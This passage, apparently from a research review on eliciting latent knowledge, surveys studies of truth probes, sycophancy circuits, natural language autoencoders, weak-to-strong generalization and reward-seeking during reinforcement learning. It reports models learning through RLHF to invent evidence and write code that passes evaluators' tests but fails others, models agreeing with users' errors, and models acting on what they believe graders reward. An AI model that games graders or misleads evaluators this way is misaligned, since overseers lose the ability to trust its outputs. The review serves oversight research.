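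Burns anticipated this kind of worry and suggested that a model has only a few truth-like features, which people could list and check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a study of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, offers some support for their view. It trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate falsehoods that people in some era believed from falsehoods they didn't. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so "people believed this" appears to be a different feature from "this is true". The study cautions that its truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

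Training a probe on correct labels doesn't guarantee that it tracks truth either. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether the model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied the same probe to later turns of the conversation. When a simulated user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. The probe was apparently tracking whichever answer the model had settled on. Llama-3-8B gave similar results after some cleaning of its answers, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

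### What a chatbot stores about its user

A chatbot's user resembles a labeler more than a story character does, because the user reads the model's answers and may judge them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for the user's age, gender, education and social class in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had chatbots generate thousands of conversations with role-played users who each had a given attribute. To train "reading" probes, they added the sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) to the conversation and used the activations at its last word. For "control" probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message.

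They also shifted the model's activations along each probe's direction to make it respond as if to an older or younger user, for example. A shift counted as successful if GPT-4 could match each response in a pair to its intended user.

| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: successful pushes | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: successful pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
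| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Social class | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at predicting the attributes but better at changing the responses, so the direction that best predicts an attribute isn't necessarily the one that most influences the responses. In one surprising case, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push toward low social class it said there were no direct flights.

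Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained simple classifiers on word and character sequences from the same conversations as the probes, without using the language model. The classifiers scored 92–98%, and every reading probe's accuracy fell within their margin of error. The conversations contain obvious clues because the chatbots were instructed to make each user's attribute show. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

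Garg proposes comparing every probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the full input:

*share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

Some truth probes, trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation, do well on this measure. They scored 97%, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 49%, so the probes recovered 94% of the headroom between that baseline and the 100% ceiling. The user probes have almost no headroom to recover, because a classifier that uses only the wording already scores close to their ceiling.

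The successful pushes are separate evidence, since word counts can't explain why changing an activation changes the response. But they show only that the chatbot responds to a strong artificial signal. They don't show that it normally estimates a user's class and relies on the estimate. A deletion test like the one on Anna's cup would help settle whether it does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces such inferences to individual neurons, using a contrived task in which users share a fact about themselves and the model writes biographical infoboxes for them.

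Even a reliable record of someone's age and class would be a poor model of their judgment, since demographics barely improved predictions of people's answers in Park and colleagues' survey simulations.

### When the answer follows the user's view

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, involves a person's judgment more directly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions preceded by a user's incorrect opinion. On average, the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made little difference, at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for users claiming different levels of expertise largely overlapped.

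In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's opinion affects the answer inside three models. They chose questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong after the user stated one. They ran each question both ways. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the activations at the last word from the run without the opinion into the run with it and checked whether the correct answer came back.

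In Llama-3.1-8B, copying began to restore the correct answer around layer 12, so the user's opinion had started to influence the last word by then. The model didn't start retrieving an answer until layer 17. For comparison, the researchers swapped the letters of two answers without stating any opinion. This also changed the letter the model gave, but copying had no effect until layer 17. The user's opinion therefore influences the last word before the model starts retrieving an answer, and biases that retrieval.

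Chen and colleagues found that a small set of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Probes could read the user's answer from these heads but could not read the correct answer well. Switching off a few of the heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely lowered its accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

The heads do more than copy words. Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it, but only four did when the user just asked "Are you sure?" In that case, several of the heads encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. So a model can change its answer when an overseer disapproves without representing what the overseer thinks is right.

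Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake still registers it as a mistake. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same few attention heads carried a signal that a statement is wrong, both when the model judged the statement alone and when a user pressed it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%.

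This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that after a user states an opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer. But their method decodes each layer as if it were the last one before the answer, so it could miss an error signal stored in another form. Silencing the heads that carry the user's view makes a model less sycophantic, and silencing those that carry the error signal makes it more so. Together the studies suggest that these models store both a person's view and some sign that it is wrong, and that both affect the answer.

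That is close to what a human simulator and a direct translator would each need. But the user has already stated the view, so the model doesn't have to predict it. Models that treat a professor and a beginner alike also aren't tracking whose judgment they follow, whereas simulating a labeler well requires accounting for her particular training and blind spots.

### Describing activations in words

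A probe can only answer a question that a researcher has thought to ask. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary English without a list of questions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a clear account of how they work:

1. The researchers run a text through the model under study and record the activation *h* at one word and one layer.
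2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a description of a few short fragments.
3. A second copy, cut off after the layer that *h* came from, reads only the description and produces a reconstruction *ĥ*. This copy is the reconstructor.
4. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer match.

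This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the preceding text. They also penalize the verbalizer for departing from the style of those summaries. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain facts that the model doesn't readily report. They used Qwen3-8B and three kinds of text: English essays by writers with nine different native languages, posts by bloggers in three age groups, and book excerpts from three historical periods. They removed texts that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen to identify the native language, age group or period, using 32 different wordings, and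 gave it either the text or descriptions of its own activations from that text. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

A writer's native language helps predict her next word, so it makes sense for a model to represent it. The model learned this without labels and doesn't reliably name the language when asked. A model's representation of its overseers might be similar in both respects. Stronger models may still be able to identify the language from the text alone, as Claude Opus 4.8 did much more accurately than Qwen.

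This result has the same weakness as one from a powerful probe. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer the writer's native language from traces of their grammar in the activation, even if Qwen never used that information. Its descriptions also often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by rewarding claims that another model could verify, but when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

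Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes closer to distinguishing between knowing the truth and following an overseer. They gave Qwen 30 questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. To check whether the mark had caused Qwen's mistake, they removed it and asked again. A judge model then tried to tell from a description alone whether the mark was responsible. Scores improved early in training, but neither more training nor an improved autoencoder raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the mark.

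Šekrst and Geld object to the method's criterion for success. A description succeeds if it lets the reconstructor find the right activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

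The method's inventors tested descriptions by removing one claim about the text at a time. Removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction most, but removing a false claim hurt it more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated. So a false claim can improve the reconstruction by being close to the truth. The rate of invented claims also didn't fall during training.

The inventors have answered part of this by intervening on the model. In one case, a description indicated that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", turned both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits connect an activation to the model's behavior, but deny that this proves the rest of the description,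 such as a claim that the activation is a *belief*. The same objection applies to descriptions of overseers. "The viewer will think the diamond is safe" might reconstruct an activation well just because the video shows a diamond. Anthropic already uses these descriptions to look for reasoning about graders, which a later section covers.

### What would count as a model of a labeler

Unlike Noor, Anna, Alice and the chatbot's user, the people who label a reporter's training data usually don't appear in the text the model reads. To find a model of these overseers, researchers would have to recover a labeler's answer that the input neither states nor describes, and show that it isn't just the answer any viewer would give.

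Suppose two teams label vault clips, and a predictor's training data include earlier work by both. Team A is told to check the diamond's reflections, and Team B is told to treat any new scratch as proof of a swap. Clips like these would distinguish four things a probe might have found, because each gives a different pattern of answers to "Is the diamond still there?"

| Clip | The fact | Typical viewer | Team A | Team B |
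|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake with wrong reflections | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fake with perfect reflections | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real diamond with a new scratch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The researchers would tell the predictor which team is labeling but leave out the instructions, so any information about the team's habits has to come from the predictor's weights. A probe for Team B should then output "no" for the scratched diamond, including on kinds of clips that were not in the probe's training data. It should also be clearly more accurate than a classifier that receives only the clip and the team's name. Otherwise, the probe may have learned Team B's rule from its own training labels, and the predictor may contain no information about the team.

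The next step would be to intervene by copying the activations that represent Team B into a run about Team A. This should change the predicted label for the scratched diamond, but not the model's answer about where the diamond is. Decoding can't replace this step. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found beliefs in its models that matched those of an ideal reasoner, but its probes could not show whether the models' predictions depended on them.

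Even if researchers confirm that the predictor contains a model of Team B, a reporter trained on Team B's labels might not use it. To find out, they could delete that model and ask the reporter again about the scratched diamond. A direct translator would still answer "yes", while a human simulator that relied on the deleted part would lose its basis for answering "no". The researchers would have to delete only the part that selects the team's view, because if the predictor stores facts and opinions together, as the models did with Anna's cup, damaging that store would disable both the direct translator and the human simulator.

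None of the studies described here runs this test on labelers. Researchers have come closer by deliberately training models on wrong answers in one context. Because they know exactly which labels were wrong, they can check whether the model still represents the correct answer internally.

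## Experiments on whether trained models copy their labelers' errors

To study what a capable model learns from a less capable labeler, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as the labeler. They worked with base models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. The accuracy of that copy is the ceiling in their main measure:

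*share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)*

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that simulated its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

On 22 standard language tasks, students nearly always beat their supervisors. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. When predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

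The students still copied many mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A student that agrees with it on 80 must have copied at least ten of its 30 errors, because only 70 of the supervisor's answers are correct. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy in all three kinds of task.

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The student seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 15 percentage points to the share recovered on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from a theoretical analysis that students should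 not train too long on weak labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get. The errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

These students had learned to predict text written mostly by people, which doesn't require a model of how one particular small network misreads a science question. In terms of the earlier bit count, nearly all of the labeler model was missing before they were trained on the labels. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so human errors may be much easier for them to copy.

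Human text could also have made the correct answers unusually easy to recover, since it contains many of them. To check this, the researchers used a student trained only on images, without labels or captions. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% test accuracy. A probe trained on the student's activations with AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, while one trained with correct labels reached 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and the probe trained with correct labels, without any training on human text.

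### Resisting the labels

Students copied far fewer of their supervisors' errors when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards confident answers, even ones that contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, where the gap is between the supervisor and the same student trained on correct labels. Most of this improvement came from copying fewer mistakes.

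They also tried stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so resembles the complexity penalty Christiano and colleagues considered. It brought no significant improvement. But their students were already poor at imitating supervisors without it, so the test provides little evidence about models that can imitate them easily.

Another result suggests that copying affects a student's answers more than its knowledge. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the base model's final activations was right 72% of the time. After the researchers trained the whole model on the weak labels, a new probe trained the same way was right 78% of the time, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. Designers couldn't use this method directly to build a reporter, because the second probe also needs correct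 labels.

### Random and systematic errors

The bit count implies that a labeler's mistakes favor the human simulator only if the simulator can predict them. Burns and colleagues tested something close to this with science questions. They trained a supervisor probe on only some of the numbers in a mid-sized model's activations. The student probe received all the numbers, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The student was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor, and its rate of agreement with the supervisor was far higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

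They then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the share of errors was the same as before. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels. With enough examples, the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones for every kind of question.

In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor probe that used 300 of the numbers. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

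Training whole models gave the same result. With the share of wrong labels fixed, how much of the gap students recovered depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students began copying them much sooner than they began copying a small model's natural mistakes. The accuracy of a company's labelers is therefore a poor guide to what a reporter will learn from them.

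*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies how to decide which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Standard systems learn this task from SemCor, a hand-labeled collection of texts, and for about a decade they scored 79–83%. The researchers had a frontier language model relabel SemCor and retrained three of these systems, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets they had not relabeled. The human labels had therefore been limiting the systems' accuracy, but the improvement doesn't establish whether the systems had copied the annotators' particular mistakes or had just learned less from inconsistent data. As in the delivery van example, the task is also narrow enough that a simple rule might reproduce a mistake.

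### Alice, Bob and the correct answer

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student model has to learn correct answers from labels that contain errors. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, instead trained models to give correct answers in one context and wrong answers in another. The training target is the correct answer when the prompt names Alice, and the output of a faulty rule when it names Bob. For instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and places every city with a positive longitude in the northern hemisphere. The researchers trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of 12 data sets and eight base models with up to 12 billion parameters.

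The researchers trained linear probes on questions with Alice's name and applied them to questions with Bob's. During training, a probe could learn to read either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output, because the two are the same for Alice, although they can differ for Bob.

The best probe mostly followed the truth, recovering 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, and it still recovered 75%. Performance here is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored 0.79 in the harder test, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

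Probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without using Bob's questions by taking the earliest one where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as one on the best layer.

The researchers had trained these models to reproduce Bob's answers, so the models could certainly predict one faulty labeler. It is therefore encouraging that the probe could still read the correct answer from them. But the probe learned from Alice, who never makes a mistake. A probe that reported "what Alice would say" would get every question right, so the experiment can't distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of the labeler who supplied the probe's labels. Distinguishing them would require Alice to be right on the easy questions and wrong on some of the hard ones, like the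 people who label SmartVault clips.

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's labels for Bob's questions and tested them on Alice's questions. The model answered Alice's questions correctly, but the probes did not track its answers. They had apparently picked up Bob's rule from the activations and kept applying it, as a human simulator would. On two data sets, the models had trouble learning Bob's errors in the first place, much as large students had trouble copying small supervisors.

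The researchers also built a detector that learns what the probes' outputs across all layers normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flags questions where they look different, without reporting an answer. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But the detector might have nothing to flag in a reporter that always works out what a labeler would say. Such a reporter uses the same procedure for honest and misleading clips, while a quirky model changes its procedure when Bob's name appears.

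*Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses the same problem by training a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, whereas earlier methods attached an external decoder. If people supply the persona's training answers, it could learn to imitate those people, as any other reporter could.

### Training without labels

Another approach is to do without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a method called internal coherence maximization, which has a base model label its own training data. It searches for the set of labels *D* with the highest score:

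*U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)*

To compute *P(D)*, the model predicts each label after seeing all the other examples with their labels, and the method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. *I(D)* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both labeled "true". The constant *α* sets the balance between *P(D)* and *I(D)*. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, removing contradictions as it goes. It occasionally accepts a change that lowers the score so it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels the search found.

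On math problems and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models trained this way did as well as models trained on correct labels. The TruthfulQA result is more relevant here because a 70-billion-parameter model trained on internet text has learned what people commonly get wrong, and a search that settled on popular belief would have scored badly.

The method also beat human labels on a task that people find hard. Given two blog posts, the model had to pick the one written by a man. Five annotators were right on 53.8% of the 48 training examples and 60% of the test examples. The method reached 80%, the same as with correct labels, while prompting the model with the annotators' labels did much worse. Labels so close to chance contain little information about the task, so the gap doesn't prove that the model copied the annotators.

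In another comparison, which used pairs of chatbot answers, the method beat training on individual people's preferences. The correct answer in that test was the majority vote of four people, so a model that perfectly simulated the average labeler would have scored very well.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built from 5,000 comparisons and no human labels. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with production-quality human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

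The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. It did no better than chance when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, a preference nobody would expect a model to guess. But a labeler's opinion could be prominent, and nothing in this method or in contrast-consistent search clearly rules it out. If a model predicts a labeler's verdicts well, those verdicts also predict one another well and needn't contradict each other, so they would score about as high as the correct labels.

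Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how serious this is. They used a related method that needs less compute instead of internal coherence maximization. This method, from Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues' *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier labels and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also tested several kinds of probe, some trained without labels and some on easy questions with correct labels.

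In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most of the methods tested lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Superficial changes had less effect than the professor's opinion. When the researchers added odd punctuation to one of the solutions, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and changing the tense mattered even less.

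In another test, the prompt asked whether a politician's statement was factually correct. Every method except an ensemble of probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. This was also true of the probe trained with correct labels on easy questions, all of which asked which of two numbers was larger.

That probe is the closest method here to honesty training on a few labels that people are sure to get right, and it did much better in a different test, which was to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The number-comparison probe, which was trained on no commands, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. SmartVault designers would face a similar shortage of bad examples, since their training clips contain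 no successful deception. The result suggests that labels from an unrelated subject may sometimes help more than plentiful data from the right one, if the model is large enough. Canavan and colleagues caution that no method was reliable across their tests, and that people might not notice a failure in real use because they would have no correct labels to check against.

### Training against hurried evaluators

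Most chatbots learn from people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers train a reward model to predict how people will rate an answer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is a model of the human overseers that engineers build deliberately and keep outside the chatbot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects people's ability to spot a model's errors. One model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

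After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the task and the reward model, but the share that was correct barely rose. Evaluators also became worse at catching mistakes. In one version of the story task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

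Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of the story result to the setup of the training code. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

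They then gave both models the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they cut the stories short again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the two versions of the story task and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found cut-off text in roughly a third of the programming prompts, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect in that task.

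*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that engineers with limited computing power often shorten long inputs, and that a reward model that isn't given the story realistically represents people who have no time to check it.

The second point is reasonable, since a judge who can't see the story is much like a SmartVault labeler who can't see the theft. But the model being trained couldn't see most of the story either, so it usually didn't know the correct answer. In the corrected version, both the model and its judge had the evidence. Neither version tests the SmartVault situation, in which the model knows the answer but its judge lacks the evidence. The programming task comes closer, because the model usually saw the whole problem while the reward depended on two easy tests.

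Wen and colleagues did not measure how well their models could predict evaluators before RLHF. The models didn't need that ability, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever gets a high reward and so can reach persuasive answers by trial and error. The experiment is good evidence about the pressure that hurried graders create, at least when they grade programs, but it can't show whether modeling its overseers makes a network respond to that pressure faster.

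### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to keep the labels the same and vary only how well the base model can already predict its labelers. Burns and colleagues came closest when they repeated their language tasks with a line added to every training and test question. The line presented the weak supervisor's answer as someone's opinion and asked what the student model thought. This made the labels trivial to copy without changing them.

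Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. With the loss term that rewards confidence, they recovered 4.6%, compared with around 80%. So students copy when copying is very easy, and the best remedy in the study mostly stops working. This agrees with the bit count, because completing the labeler model and aiming it both now take almost no bits. However, these students could read the supervisor's answer in the prompt. A predictor that only stores knowledge of people would still have to work out what they would say about each new clip.

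*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests whether the similarity between a supervisor and a student before training predicts how much the student gains. It uses four supervisors and three students, and each supervisor teaches more than one student. But the students differ in many ways besides how well they could predict their supervisor, and two models can make the same mistakes without either containing a model of the other. The next section describes experiments in which researchers changed what a model believes about its grader.

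A direct test could use a simulated vault, where the simulator records the diamond's position whatever the camera shows. The previous section's two teams of labelers would suit it well, with Team A checking reflections and Team B distrusting scratches. The test would have four steps:

1. Train a predictor on video and actions until a probe can read from its activations where the diamond is, even when the camera has been fooled.
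2. Make three copies and train each further on the same new clips, which include misleading ones, with a written verdict attached to each clip. The first copy gets Team A's verdicts and the second gets Team B's. The third gets Team A's verdicts shuffled among the clips, so it learns their wording but not what fools the team.
3. Attach a reporter to each copy and train all three on identical labels from Team A. Use only clips that both teams judge correctly, such as untouched diamonds and thefts in plain view.
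4. Ask each reporter "Is the diamond still there?" about clips that fool at least one team.

The answers would distinguish four kinds of reporter:

| What the reporter learned | Fake with wrong reflections | Fake with perfect reflections | Real diamond with a new scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | No | No | Yes |
| Team A's judgment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Team B's judgment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether a diamond is visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |

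All the training labels are correct and the same for each reporter, so a consistent difference between the reporters would have to come from their predictors. If the second reporter calls a scratched diamond a fake, it can't have learned that from its labels, because Team B supplied none of them. If all three reporters answer correctly, a stored model of the labelers was not enough to make a reporter copy them. If all three answer "yes" whenever a diamond is visible, they have learned a simple visual rule and the stored model of the labelers made no difference, as could happen with the delivery van.

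The researchers would have to repeat the training from many random starting points, because the starting point alone can change what a probe learns, as it did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. After the second step, they should also confirm that each copy of the model still represents the diamond's real position. Without that check, a wrong answer might mean that the model no longer represents the position, rather than that it has learned to copy the labelers' errors.

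The third copy isn't a perfect control. Its shuffled verdicts are unrelated to the clips, so it can't learn from them what words like "fake" refer to, and that knowledge could help an honest reporter. Comparing the first two copies avoids this problem because both teams use the words for real features of the clips.

Researchers could vary the number of verdicts in the second step to look for the break-even point that the bit count predicts. They could then add a few wrong labels in the third step, either at random or following Team A's blind spot, and measure how many of each kind it takes to turn an honest reporter into a copying one.

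Even a clear result might not fully apply to language models. Verdicts from a recent round of training may be much more prominent in a predictor than what it has gradually learned about people from ordinary text, so the test could overstate how readily a reporter would use that older knowledge.

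## Frontier models that represent their graders during training

Developers already use reinforcement learning late in the training of frontier models. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a language model that applies a rubric, or a reward model fitted to people's preferences. The model never has to predict the score, so knowing about the grader doesn't directly lower its loss and helps only if it changes what the model does.

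### How knowledge of a grader can spread

Suppose a model reasons about the tests in 10 of every 100 attempts at a programming task, and that those attempts pass 60% of the time while the rest pass 40%. If a training step reweighted attempts in proportion to how often they pass, the model would reason about the tests in about 14 of every 100, even though the tests score only the code.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive this effect mathematically in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and relative success. In the example, relative success is an attempt's pass rate divided by the overall pass rate of 42%, and the covariance is 0.043, which is the rise from 10% to 14.3%. In language models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement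 learning method, the paper's estimates closely tracked the changes observed in sampled outputs.

Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Training that reinforces high-scoring behavior increases reward-seeking only if reward-seeking correlates with higher scores, and a model can score well without it. In the extreme case, a model could memorize a good action for every training task without having any concept of reward.

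*Physics of RL*, a post that presents a toy model of this competition, treats every attempt as either reasoning about reward or not. In each environment, meaning a kind of task with its own grading, the expected reward is:

*p · r + (1 − p) · l*

Here *p* is the chance that the model reasons about reward, *r* is the average reward when it does, and *l* is the average reward when it relies on habits that suit that environment. Training increases *p* as long as *r* is larger than *l*, but it also improves those habits, which raises *l*. If *p* starts out tiny, *l* may reach *r* before reasoning about reward becomes common.

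Adding environments can change the outcome if reasoning about reward transfers between them and local habits don't. Training in each environment then helps to raise *p* in all the others, while each set of habits improves only through training in its own environment. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more environments it takes for the reasoning to overtake the habits. This result assumes that reasoning about reward brings an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as other skills. Researchers would have to measure both in a real training run.

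Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account of why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They describe the training pressures behind such changes quantitatively and tested their framework on several models and training setups. If more varied training does favor reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests, developers have a problem. They usually add variety when a model has learned the wrong lesson from its training tasks, but a model that correctly anticipates each new grader will score well on the added tasks too.

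### Giving models opposite beliefs about the grader

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. Researchers have the same difficulty telling a human simulator from a direct translator using only clips that labelers judge correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that follow the grader from those that follow the developers by changing what a model believes about its grader and measuring how much its behavior shifts to match.

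They change the model's beliefs with synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos, transcripts and textbook pages from an imaginary world in which some claim is true, and the researchers train the model under study to predict this text. Marks and colleagues had used such documents to teach a model about the biases of reward models in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Højmark and colleagues write that the model then generalized to behave in line with what it had learned. So a model can apparently use facts about a grader that it learned only by reading.

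Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe it. A capable model might also recognize the statement as a test and choose whatever it expects the evaluators to approve. Højmark and colleagues saw some models side with users over the stated grader because the models thought real graders would reward loyalty to users.

The researchers began with coding style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with an explicit loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. The documents described an authority's preferences but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model had no example to imitate.

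Early attempts that described only one authority failed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European Union law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership endorsed the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns its grader's preferences may adopt them because it assumes users share them.

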